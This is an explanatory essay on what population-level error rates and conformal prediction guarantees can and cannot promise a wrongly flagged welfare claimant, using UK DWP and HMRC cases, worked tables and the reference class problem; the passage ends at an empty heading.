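# Population-level error guarantees and the individual's claim to justification in automated decisions

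## What an error rate tells and what a person can ask

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people or select people for staff to review. Banks use them to assess loan applications, courts to assess defendants who may get bail, and welfare agencies to flag claims that may be wrong. Whoever runs such a system usually defends it by citing how often it is right, or how rarely it makes a particular mistake, over many cases. A promise that the error rate across a population will not exceed a certain level is a *population-level error guarantee*, and it does not cover any particular member of that population.

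The *decision-subject*, the person the system decides about, may want reasons, evidence or a hearing that bear on her own case. A woman whose benefit stops, for example, can ask for these, and this demand is her *claim to justification*. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, describes two appealing ideas. One is the strong intuition that showing something to be true of many people just like you differs from showing it to be true of you. The other is that accurate verdicts are always worth having, even where other values outweigh them. Chiao doubts that the intuition is as decisive as it feels.

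Since 2021, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to screen requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. New claimants can take these repayable advances before their first regular payment. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review in November 2026, with staff making all the decisions.

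### How a claim becomes a flag

Such a system starts from *features*, which are recorded facts about a case, such as the size of a household or the earnings a claimant reported each month. The agency gathers past cases in which staff established the outcome, and a learning algorithm searches them for combinations of features that went with that outcome. This produces a *model*, a formula that takes the features of a new claim and returns a number, the *score*. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, describes a model whose inputs are characteristics of the claim and whose output is the probability that the request is fraudulent.

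A score can lead to a decision only once somebody sets a *threshold*. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the DWP's model flags claimants who score above the threshold, and staff then review them. If the agency lowers the threshold, the model flags more of the people it is meant to find, but also more of everyone else. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so the data cannot settle it.

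The consequences of a *flag* vary widely. At the DWP, it sends the request to an employee, who approves or declines the advance without seeing a risk rating or knowing that a model made the referral. A minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) adds that the department uses no AI model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. In 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), matched Child Benefit records with airline travel data to look for claimants who had left the country. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants, immediately suspended their payments, and wrote to ask them for proof of residence. The match used a fixed rule rather than a learned score, but it had the same effect on claimants as a high score that triggered an automatic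 suspension.

### The error measures on one example

Suppose a benefits agency screens 100,000 claimants and has overpaid 2,000 of them, some of whom may have forgotten to report a change. The system flags 90% of the overpaid claimants and clears 98% of the other 98,000.

| | Overpaid | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 1,960 | 3,760 |
| Cleared | 200 | 96,040 | 96,240 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

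The 2% proportion of overpaid claimants is roughly realistic. HMRC put fraud and error in Child Benefit at 2.0% of spending in 2024–25, and the minister gave 2.2% for benefit fraud generally. Both figures are shares of money, so the share of people could be higher or lower.

Four measures come out of the table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- The *false positive rate* is the share of honest claimants whom the system wrongly flags: 1,960 / 98,000 = 2%.
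- The *false negative rate* is the share of overpaid claimants whom it misses: 200 / 2,000 = 10%.
- The *positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of flagged claimants whom the agency really has overpaid: 1,800 / 3,760 ≈ 48%.
- *Overall accuracy* is the share of all claimants whom the system sorts correctly: (1,800 + 96,040) / 100,000 ≈ 97.8%.

So a system that is 97.8% accurate is wrong about 52% of the people it flags. There is no trick in this. Honest claimants outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1, and 2% of a very large group comes to more people than 90% of a small one. With *p* for the proportion of overpaid claimants, the general formula is

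$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{0.90\,p}{0.90\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)}$$

At *p* = 0.02 this gives 48%, and at *p* = 0.20 it gives 92%, with the same model and threshold. The reliability of a flag therefore depends on the population as well as the system, so an agency that quotes only the false positive rate omits information a flagged person would need.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. If the agency switched the system off and flagged nobody, it would be right about 98,000 of 100,000 claimants, or 98%, which is slightly better than the system's accuracy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, gives the similar example of a filter that labels every email as spam. If 90% of messages are spam, the filter is 90% accurate but useless. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) therefore advises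 organisations to break the figure down into measures like precision.

Wrong flags do occur in these proportions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 738* records that two-thirds of the housing benefit claims flagged by a DWP algorithm were legitimate. In the Child Benefit exercise, the National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed ineligibility in 38% of the matches it investigated, while 59% proved eligible or dropped out after a check of payroll records. The pilot had confirmed a higher share as ineligible, 54%. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without further documents. If that is correct, the measured error rate depends partly on how hard the agency makes it to prove a mistake, and some people counted as ineligible in the pilot may only have lacked the documents.

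Agencies do not always publish the measure that a flagged person would want. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the DWP's fairness review of its advances model, reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraudulent requests than a random sample. That ratio would be the same whether 6% or 60% of the flagged requests were fraudulent.

### What a flagged claimant may ask for

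Nora, for example, is one of the 1,960. She works irregular shifts, so her earnings vary from month to month, and she has reported every payslip on time. Many people whom the agency overpaid in the past had similar earnings. The system flags her, and the agency suspends her payment and asks her to show that the award was right. She can ask for several things, which are easy to confuse.

She may want the *reasons* for the decision: which facts about her claim led to the flag, and why those facts count. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats an applicant's ability to understand the main reasons for an adverse decision as a minimum requirement for welfare systems. Agencies have a motive to withhold these reasons. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) counted 17 fields from which the DWP had removed detail in its public record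 of the advances model. The department says the details could help fraudsters.

*Evidence* about her own case would support the belief that the agency overpaid her, whereas a reason explains why the system flagged her. She could have one without the other. "Your earnings vary, as the earnings of many overpaid claimants do" explains the flag well but doesn't show whether her payslips match her award. The ICO describes the outputs of such systems as statistically informed guesses and wants organisations to record them as guesses. Better evidence is often easy to get. HMRC, for example, held payroll records that could show whether a claimant was still working in Britain. It checked them before opening enquiries in the pilot, but in the rollout it moved this check to the end of the process because it judged the check too complicated for its temporary staff.

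Nora may also notice that a colleague on the same rota, with nearly the same earnings, still has his money. Her complaint is then about *like treatment*, the principle that the agency should treat people alike unless it has grounds to treat them differently. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, say people reasonably expect this of any consequential decision. Her complaint stands even if the agency has overpaid her, because it is about how the agency treated her compared with her colleague, not whether her award was correct.

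A *hearing* is a person's chance to put their side to someone who can change the outcome. Software limits what they can say to the boxes on the form. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an assessor for a state care programme who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A human official who knew the whole story would have seen at once that this was absurd. The timing of a hearing also matters. HMRC at first suspended payments before asking questions, but in 2026 it began to give claimants a month to prove their eligibility before any suspension.

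*Correction* means that the agency puts the mistake right by restoring the payment, amending the record and compensating for the loss. Correction and a hearing can each happen without the other. HMRC, for example, had automatically reinstated payments for roughly 40% of eligible Child Benefit claimants by mid-November 2025. Correction can also burden the person seeking it. In the first rollout, people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries received a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions. *Just AI Governance* argues that an agency should not shift the burden of correcting its errors excessively onto applicants.

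Even if Nora gets all of this and the agency restores her money after six weeks, she can still ask why she should bear the harm of an error that she did nothing to cause. That harm can be severe. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma among the thousands of people around the world whom fraud-detection algorithms have wrongly accused. Compensation is often small, and by April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200. Nora's demand is a moral one, so no further fact about her earnings would meet it. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) proposes a test for it, which an action passes only if everyone it affects could reasonably accept the principles behind it.

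Only the demands for correction and for an account of the cost depend on Nora being honest. An overpaid claimant has the same right to ask for reasons, evidence, the same treatment as similar cases, and a hearing, and when the agency flags a claim, it does not know which kind of claimant it is dealing with.

### What the 97.8% could satisfy

The question is which of these demands, if any, an accuracy of 97.8% satisfies. The figure is the same for Nora, for the 1,800 people whom the system flagged rightly and for the 96,040 whom it cleared, so it cannot by itself show that she belongs with one group rather than the other. Nor is it the chance that her flag is correct, though it is easy to misread that way. Given only that the system flagged her, it is slightly more likely than not that the agency paid her correctly.

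Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, raise the same objection to all such measures, including accuracy, precision and recall (the share of true cases that a system finds). These are averages, and a good average guarantees nothing about a given person. They conclude that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule suits the person being judged, and that the more harm a decision can do, the more care the decision-maker should take to rule out an exception. On their view, Nora does not first have to prove that the system was wrong about her.

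The agency has a serious reply, at least about the burden of checking. To find the same 1,800 overpaid claimants by random checks, it would have to review about 90,000 people, some 88,200 of them honest. The DWP defends its advances model in a similar way, arguing that demanding full evidence from every applicant would add steps for all legitimate claimants. This is a real reason for having the system, and the agency could give it to Nora. But it applies to her only as one of 98,000 honest claimants, and it would be the same if the system had flagged someone else. The hardest part of the question is whether such a reason can ever be enough for the person who is wrongly flagged.

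Whether error rates are equal between social groups is a separate question, which has taken up much of the debate about algorithmic fairness. Castro, in *Just Machines*, describes that debate as a contest between equal accuracy across groups and scores that mean the same thing in every group. Mathematical results show that these two standards are often incompatible. The DWP's fairness review, which belongs to this debate, found that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, although staff rejected the referred requests at about the same rate in both groups. The department undertook to retrain the model.

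A disparity like that may be a grave wrong, but removing it would not answer Nora's questions. If the agency made the false positive rate exactly 2% for every age group and nationality, the system would still flag 1,960 honest people. *The Fairness Field Guide* notes that statistical fairness measures protect the "average" member of a disadvantaged group but do not secure fairness for individuals. Nora could belong to the group with the best treatment and still not know why her money stopped.

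## What a statistical guarantee covers and whom it leaves out

The 2% false positive rate in the example was measured on past cases, and nothing so far ensures that it will be as low for next month's claimants. Statisticians can prove a limit on the error rate in advance from a finite number of past cases, whatever model the agency uses. The best-known method is *conformal prediction*, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. Few population-level error guarantees rest on weaker assumptions, so it is a good case for examining what such a guarantee can give Nora.

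### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose the agency wants to estimate each claimant's correct monthly award and attach a range to the estimate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the simplest version of the method, which has five steps.

1. The agency divides its past cases in two and trains a model on one part.
2. It holds out the other *n* cases, the *calibration data*, for which staff have established the correct award.
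3. For each held-out case it computes a score, which is higher the worse the case fits the model. Here the score is the number of pounds by which the estimate missed the correct award.
4. It sorts the *n* scores and takes the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as its cut-off. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the error rate that the agency will tolerate.
5. For a new claimant, it reports every award whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

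With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest miss. If that miss is £40, every new claimant gets a range of £40 either side of the estimate. Write *X* for a claimant's features, *Y* for the correct award and *C*(*X*) for the range. The new claimant is number *n* + 1, and the guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee follows from ranking the new claimant's miss with the other 99 by size. If the new case differs from the old ones only in having come last, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This probability doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model makes large misses, so its ranges are wide and useless, but they still contain the right award nine times in ten.

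The argument rests on one assumption, *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent random draws from a single population satisfy it. An agency's files may well violate it, because staff usually learn the truth only about claims that someone chose to investigate, and those are not a random sample of claimants. An agency that wants the guarantee may first have to check some claimants at random.

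The same procedure can control the false positive rate. The agency takes the risk scores of claimants it knows to be honest and sets the flagging threshold by the formula with α = 0.02. With 99 honest claimants, the threshold is the 98th smallest score, and a new honest claimant has at most a 2% chance of exceeding it. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this guarantee *label-conditional* coverage because it holds separately for each true outcome.

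### What the probability averages over

The 90% is a probability over two draws, one of the new claimant and one of the calibration data. But the agency draws its calibration data only once and then applies the same cut-off to everybody. If that sample is unrepresentative, the error rate is too high for every later batch of claimants.

When the cases are independent and no two scores tie, the true coverage varies across possible calibration samples according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points. About 6% of samples would leave the agency with true coverage below 85%. With 9,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

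An agency can also guard against an unrepresentative calibration sample by aiming for a slightly lower error rate, so that only a small, stated share of possible samples would push the true rate over the limit. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) recounts how statisticians have studied such *tolerance regions* since the 1940s. This resolves most of the worry about the calibration data, but the guarantee is still an average over claimants, which matters more to Nora.

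### How a true average hides a bad rate

A *marginal guarantee* holds on average over everyone the procedure is applied to. A 90% marginal guarantee can be met with coverage of 94.4% in nine tenths of the population and 50% in the remaining tenth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, provided that they are right often enough for older patients.

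The benefits agency could be in the same position. Suppose that 90,000 of its claimants have regular earnings and 10,000 have irregular earnings, that it has overpaid 2% of each group, and that the system catches 90% of the overpaid people in each group.

| | Regular earnings | Irregular earnings | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Honest | 88,200 | 9,800 | 98,000 |
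| Honest but flagged | 882 | 1,078 | 1,960 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Overpaid and flagged | 1,620 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 14% | 48% |

The right-hand column is unchanged, and the agency's 2% is still correct. Yet an honest person with irregular earnings is eleven times as likely to be flagged as an honest person with regular earnings. People with irregular earnings, including Nora, make up a tenth of claimants but receive 55% of the wrong flags. By the earlier calculation, Nora's flag had a 48% chance of being right. Among people with irregular earnings, only 14% of flags are right, although the agency overpays this group no more often than anyone else.

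### Why nobody can guarantee a rate for each exact set of features

The natural remedy is a *conditional guarantee*, which holds separately for people with given features. In its strongest form it would hold for every possible set of features *x*:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}=x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

If the agency recorded only whether a claimant's earnings were regular, it could easily do this by calibrating a separate cut-off for each of the two values. Real records contain many more features, some of them continuous, such as the exact pattern of a year's pay. For continuous features, Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can give the guarantee for every possible population. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method that met the condition would produce ranges of infinite expected length.

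The proof starts with any set of features *x*, say Nora's, and any award *y*. It compares the real population with a second one that is identical except that, with some tiny probability ε, it yields a planted person with exactly the features *x* and the correct award *y*. In a sample of *n* cases, the chance of meeting a planted person is at most *n*ε. If ε is small enough, data from the two populations will almost always look the same, and the method will give the same ranges for both. But in the second population everyone with features *x* has the award *y*, so a valid method must include *y* in the range for *x* at least 90% of the time, and it must therefore do so in the real population too. Since *y* could be any award, the range for Nora must include each conceivable award at least 90% of the time.

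A useless method already achieves this by ignoring the data and reporting "any award at all" with probability 90% and an empty range otherwise. The theorem means that no method valid for every population can be more informative than that. This holds even if the real population is simple and smooth, because the method must still protect against every other population. Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. If "overpaid" and "honest" must each appear in the answer at least 90% of the time, then both appear together at least 80% of the time, and the agency learns nothing about the people who receive both.

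In August 2026, Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas published a shorter proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. It treats a prediction range as a statistical test that rejects every value outside the range. They show that a test valid for every population can do no better at a single point than one that rejects at random. They also describe a case in which the guarantee is possible, where the outcome is a straight-line function of the features plus bell-shaped noise of constant spread. The textbook regression interval then has exactly the stated coverage at every *x*.

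An agency can't have a conditional guarantee without assuming something about the population. It could assume that people with similar records have similar outcomes, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption, which may fail for Nora. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) describes the choice as either adding such structure or settling for a statement about ever larger samples. For smooth populations, the paper's local method has an error of order (log *n* / *n*)^(*s*/(2*s* + *d*)), where *s* measures smoothness and *d* is the number of features. With *s* = 1 and 100,000 cases, that quantity is about 0.05 for one feature and 0.47 for ten. Constant factors would change both numbers, but the second is too large to be reassuring.

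The theorem does not apply to the agency's records, which are not truly continuous because pay comes in whole pence, but this does not help the agency much. Twenty yes-or-no features already define 1,048,576 possible records, ten times the number of claimants, so most combinations would have no calibration cases.

The theorems limit what anyone can prove from data alone about the system's accuracy for people like Nora. The system may still be excellent for them. Even a perfect conditional guarantee would allow errors in 10% of cases with exactly her record. Whether she has a further risk that is hers alone is as much a philosophical question as a statistical one.

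### The price of covering every sizeable group

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, one that holds for every group making up at least a share δ of the population rather than for every exact record. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, coverage would have to reach 90% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups nobody has thought of yet.

There is a crude way to achieve this. If the method misses only 1% of people overall, then even if all the misses fall on one tenth of the population, they amount to 10% of that tenth. In general, an overall miss rate of αδ is enough:

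$$\alpha\delta \;\ge\; P(\text{miss}) \;\ge\; P(\text{miss and in group}) \;\ge\; \delta \cdot P(\text{miss} \mid \text{in group})$$

Their paper shows that no method can do substantially better. When features are continuous, no two people have exactly the same record, so once the outcomes are known, one can always use features alone to define a group containing only the people whose outcomes were unusual. A method that must cover all such groups must cover rare outcomes as well as ordinary ones, which widens everyone's range. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the estimate and a 99% range extends 2.58, so moving from 90% to 99% makes the ranges 57% wider. For groups as small as a hundredth of the population, the agency would need 99.9% coverage overall and ranges twice as wide as the original.

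The crude method also works for flags. To ensure that no group containing a tenth of its honest claimants has a false positive rate above 2%, the agency could set the overall rate at 0.2%, which would mean 196 wrong flags instead of 1,960. It would have to raise the threshold, and it would then miss many of the 1,800 overpaid people it now finds. An agency that declines this option is choosing to detect more overpayments rather than protect more honest claimants. Nora would be safer under the stricter threshold, but she could still be one of the 196 people wrongly flagged.

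### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

If the agency defines groups beforehand by earnings pattern, it can calibrate a separate threshold for each group and hold each false positive rate to 2%. There would still be about 1,960 wrong flags, but only 196 would fall on people with irregular earnings, down from 1,078. As a result, the agency would miss more of the overpaid people in that group and catch more in the other group. This method is called *Mondrian* conformal prediction, and its groups can depend on the outcome as well as the features, as "honest people with irregular earnings" does.

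A guarantee for each group requires enough calibration cases from that group. For an error that either happens or doesn't, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) show in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that the minimum is 1/α − 1 cases, where α is the error limit. A 2% limit therefore requires at least 49. With fewer, their procedure falls back on its most cautious setting, which here would mean flagging nobody in the group. Above the minimum, a small sample still requires a more cautious threshold. With 99 honest cases, the agency must choose a threshold that wrongly flags no more than about 1% of them to guarantee a 2% limit for newcomers.

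People belong to many groups at once. Nora might have irregular earnings, live alone and have moved house in March, and there may be too few cases like hers to set a separate threshold for every such combination. Aldirawi and Guo compare two ways to handle overlapping groups. The agency can calibrate each group separately and give a person the union of the resulting ranges, or it can calibrate the combined range directly. Both methods keep the error rate within its limit in every group, though only on average over calibration draws. Neither method always gives narrower ranges than the other.

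Barber and colleagues also let the groups be neighbourhoods, so that the method has to cover every sufficiently large set of people who lie within some distance of a given point. This would bring the guarantee closer to what a patient or claimant wants. How wide the ranges must be depends on how finely the collection of groups can divide up the data, which statisticians measure by its *VC dimension*. For neighbourhoods in *d* features, it is *d* + 1. When it exceeds about twice the number of cases, the ranges must be as wide as if they had to cover every sizeable group. When it is well below δ*n*/log²*n*, they come close to the best that the underlying model allows. With δ = 0.1, that quantity is about 12 for 10,000 calibration cases and 75 for 100,000, while neighbourhoods in twenty features have a VC dimension of 21. Somebody must also choose the measure of distance, and Nora may dispute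 who counts as similar to her.

### From groups to weightings

A group is a special case of a weighting, in which members count fully and everyone else counts for nothing. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, explains why this helps. Exact conditional coverage at 1 − α is equivalent to the requirement that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(X)\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0$$

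for every bounded weighting *w* of the features, where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the range contains the truth and 0 if it does not. Equal weights for everyone give the marginal guarantee. A weight of 1 for irregular earnings and 0 for regular earnings gives the guarantee for Nora's group, and a weight that rises with rent gives a guarantee for a population tilted towards people who pay more.

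Since no useful method can satisfy the condition for all weightings, *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) fixes a class of them in advance, such as all weighted sums of ten chosen quantities. The cut-off is a function of the features instead of one number for everybody, and it is fitted so that misses balance out across the whole class. Duchi studies a version that needs less computation, which fits the function once from the calibration data, and bounds how far coverage can fall short for every non-negative weighting in the class simultaneously. With ten quantities, 10,000 cases and α = 0.1, the bound is about 3 percentage points for the whole population and 9 for a group that makes up a tenth of it, before multiplying by a constant factor. People in small groups therefore get a weaker guarantee, even when the agency has named their group.

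*Multicalibration* applies a similar idea to risk scores. A score is *calibrated* if, among people with a score of 48%, about 48% turn out to have the property. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a large collection, and a weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, requires only that predictions be right on average in each group. Suppose the model gives all 3,760 flagged people in the table a score of 48%, which is calibrated overall. If the collection includes people with irregular earnings, multicalibration requires the model to lower their score to 14% and raise the others' to 65%. An agency that acts only on scores above 40% would then take no action against Nora. This protection would depend on someone having included irregular earnings in the collection, and her score would still be the rate among 1,258 flagged people with irregular earnings rather than an assessment of her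 own case.

*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) shows that most of the relaxed guarantees amount to a choice of weightings. The paper cites Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) for these conditions. The exact conditional guarantee corresponds to weightings that put all the weight on a single point, which a usable class of weightings has to exclude.

Lee and Ren propose limiting a measure that counts large failures more heavily than the plain average of local error rates does. In the main version of their proposal, this measure is the square root of the average *squared* rate. The population with error rates of 5.6% and 50% passes a 10% limit on the plain average but fails the same limit on the new measure, where it scores 16.7%. A 10% limit on the plain average allows up to a fifth of neighbourhoods to have error rates of 50%, whereas the squared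 version allows at most 4%. Lee and Ren can guarantee their limit exactly, for finite samples and without assumptions about the population's shape. The guarantee still permits a badly served minority, though a smaller one, and does not identify its members.

Later research has worked within the same limit. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) aims to keep marginal guarantees exact while achieving conditional coverage approximately or in the limit of large samples. The methods it surveys use better scores or give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. These methods can considerably improve Nora's treatment in practice, and an agency has good reason to use them. But for her exact record they offer only an approximation, and the agency may have no way to check its error.

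### When the population changes

All of these guarantees assume that new claimants resemble those in the calibration data, or differ from them only in ways that the method allows for. Suppose irregular work spreads, and the share of claimants with irregular earnings rises from 10% to 30%. Even though the model, the threshold and the rates within each group stay the same, the overall false positive rate rises from 2% to 4%, and the agency wrongly flags 3,920 people.

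Such a change, in which the mix of features shifts but people with the same features behave as before, is a *covariate shift*. Separate thresholds for the two earnings groups would protect the agency against this shift, because a rate of 2% in each group remains 2% in any mixture of them. The method of Gibbs and colleagues extends this protection to every shift that corresponds to a weighting in the chosen class. With a rich enough class, it gives approximate guarantees for any covariate shift.

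Other methods reweight the calibration data to match the new population, which requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of person has become. Early versions treated these weights as known. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) instead estimates them using records from the new population whose outcomes are still unknown, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

In practice, it is hard to know which shift to prepare for. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that the right class of shifts is typically unknown. In its experiments with the method of Gibbs and colleagues on collections of corrupted photographs and wildlife images, no obvious class described the changes, so the experimenters used a general-purpose one that had worked best in preliminary runs. A benefits agency would likewise have to guess which kinds of claimant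 a recession will bring.

The relation between features and outcomes can also change. If a new reporting rule leads honest people to file earnings in a pattern that used to signal overpayment, reweighting by features cannot correct the threshold. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers some of these changes because its weightings can depend on outcomes as well as features, but again only within a class fixed beforehand. The agency can detect a change in the mix of claimants from incoming claims, but it has to check people again to detect a change in how their records relate to overpayment.

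## Whether a person has a risk of their own

Even a perfect guarantee for everyone with Nora's exact record would be a statement about a group. Nora may want to know how likely it is that the agency overpaid her in particular, and it is not obvious that this question has an answer. People disagree about what the probability of a single event means. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a survey in which pedestrians in five cities explained what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Some people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Amsterdam thought the figure gave the amount of rain. Meteorologists mean that when the weather is like today's, it rains the next day in three cases out of ten. On that reading, a 30% risk that the agency overpaid Nora means that it overpaid three out of ten people like her, but it is hard to decide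 who is like her.

### One claimant and six frequencies

Suppose the agency later learns the truth about every claimant and counts the overpaid people in six groups to which Nora belongs.

| Group | People | Overpaid | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Flagged | 3,760 | 1,800 | 48% |
| Flagged, irregular earnings | 1,258 | 180 | 14% |
| The same, and moved house this year | 60 | 18 | 30% |
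| Flagged, irregular earnings, every payslip on time | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| The same, and moved house this year | 5 | 1 | 20% |

All six frequencies are correct, and they range from 2% to 48%. A *reference class* is the group whose frequency someone uses to assign a probability to one of its members. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that any event belongs to many such classes, which give different probabilities. This is called the *reference class problem*.

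The narrowest class takes account of the most information, but five people are too few for a reliable frequency. One more overpayment among them would have doubled it to 40%. If the agency also matches people on rent and street, only Nora is left. The frequency in a class of one is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the agency overpaid her, which is what it wanted to find out. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, adds that such a class defeats the purpose of having classes. Frequencies are useful for inferring unknown cases from known ones, and a class of one contains no other case to learn from.

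Perhaps, as more details about a person are used to narrow the class, the frequency would settle on a stable value before the class ran out of people. Dawid calls this hypothetical value "deep" risk. He sees little evidence that it exists, and evidence would be hard to gather because each added detail leaves fewer people to count. Even for a coin, enough detail about the thumb, the air and the table might make the toss predictable, and the deep probability of heads would then be 0 or 1.

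### What the probability of one event could be

On the *frequency* interpretation, a probability is a proportion in a group, or the value that the proportion approaches as trials are repeated endlessly. Nora then has no risk of her own and is only a member of the group in each row of the table.

A *propensity* is the tendency of a particular thing or situation to produce an outcome, as a lump of arsenic tends to kill whoever swallows it. The philosopher Karl Popper championed this interpretation of probability in 1959. A propensity would belong to the individual case, but Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure one except by looking at frequencies. The interpretation also suits Nora's case badly. A defendant might have a propensity to miss a future court date, but the agency either has or hasn't already overpaid Nora, and the only uncertainty is in what the agency knows.

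The third interpretation treats probability as a *degree of belief*, which a person can express as the odds at which they would bet. This lets a single event have a probability, but the number depends on who holds the belief and what they know, so two people can give different numbers without either being mistaken. An official who has seen only the flag might put the chance of an overpayment at 48%, while Nora, who has her payslips and award letter, might put it close to zero.

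Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that changing the interpretation of probability does not remove the reference class problem. A propensity depends on how one describes the situation that has it, and a degree of belief constrained by evidence depends on how one classifies the evidence. A degree of belief constrained by nothing avoids the problem, but it gives nobody else a reason to act on it. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein note in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that Bayesians, who update degrees of belief as evidence comes in, face a similar problem in choosing their starting beliefs.

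Hájek separates the question of which probability is true from that of which to use. On the first, he holds that every probability is relative to a description, so 14% given one description of Nora does not conflict with 3% given another. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) likewise treats probabilities as things people construct, and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. That may be right about truth, but the agency still has to choose which probability to use. It may suspend Nora's payment if it uses 48%, and will probably leave her alone if it uses 3%.

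### From groups to individuals and back

Dawid distinguishes two ways of connecting individual risks with group frequencies. The usual one starts from the group, with the agency picking a class and using its frequency as the risk for each member. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can justify this if she knows nothing that would lead her to distinguish between the members, but not once she learns something relevant about one of them.

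The available data can support several estimates of one person's risk. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams and 60% of other students failed statistics. If nobody knows which students are able or which exams are hard, either figure is a defensible estimate of Karl's risk of failing, but each ignores the information in the other. A combined estimate exists in principle, but it requires advanced mathematics and is hard to compute.

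The opposite approach starts with individuals. A forecaster assigns a probability to each case, on whatever grounds, and others test the forecasts against what happens. Forecasts can be right on average without any skill, as when someone announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains on half of all days. Dawid therefore also tests the forecasts on subsets of cases that one can pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. He proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such test, their forecasts must grow ever closer as cases accumulate.

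This result holds only in the limit, although it seems to recover individual risks from group data. One could change the forecasts for any finite number of people, including Nora, and still pass every test. No method is guaranteed to pass the tests whatever the outcomes. The forecasts the two people converge on also depend on their information, so forecasters with payroll records would settle on different numbers for the same claimants.

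Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, although well-tested forecasts are still worth having. He suggests that a statute could limit forecasters to a short list of facts, because forecasts based on fewer details are easier to test. A person could then appeal on the ground that the forecast left out relevant evidence, such as Nora's payslips, but she would have to show this herself. Cen and Raghavan, by contrast, would have the agency rule out that she is an exception before it acts.

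Kotsoglou objects to the inference from group to individual itself, at least as a basis for legal verdicts. In the earlier example, the agency flags 2,502 people with regular earnings and has overpaid 65% of them. If that rate were enough to conclude that the agency overpaid one of them, it would be enough to conclude the same about all 2,502, including the 882 whom it paid correctly. Kotsoglou calls this a "wholesale approach" and argues that whether to accept it depends on a legal system's values and cannot be settled by mathematics. His argument shows that the agency cannot use a rate to distinguish Nora from an overpaid person in the same class. It is weaker against using the rate to decide whose records to open, since the agency can do that without concluding anything about any one person.

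### The dispute over margins of error

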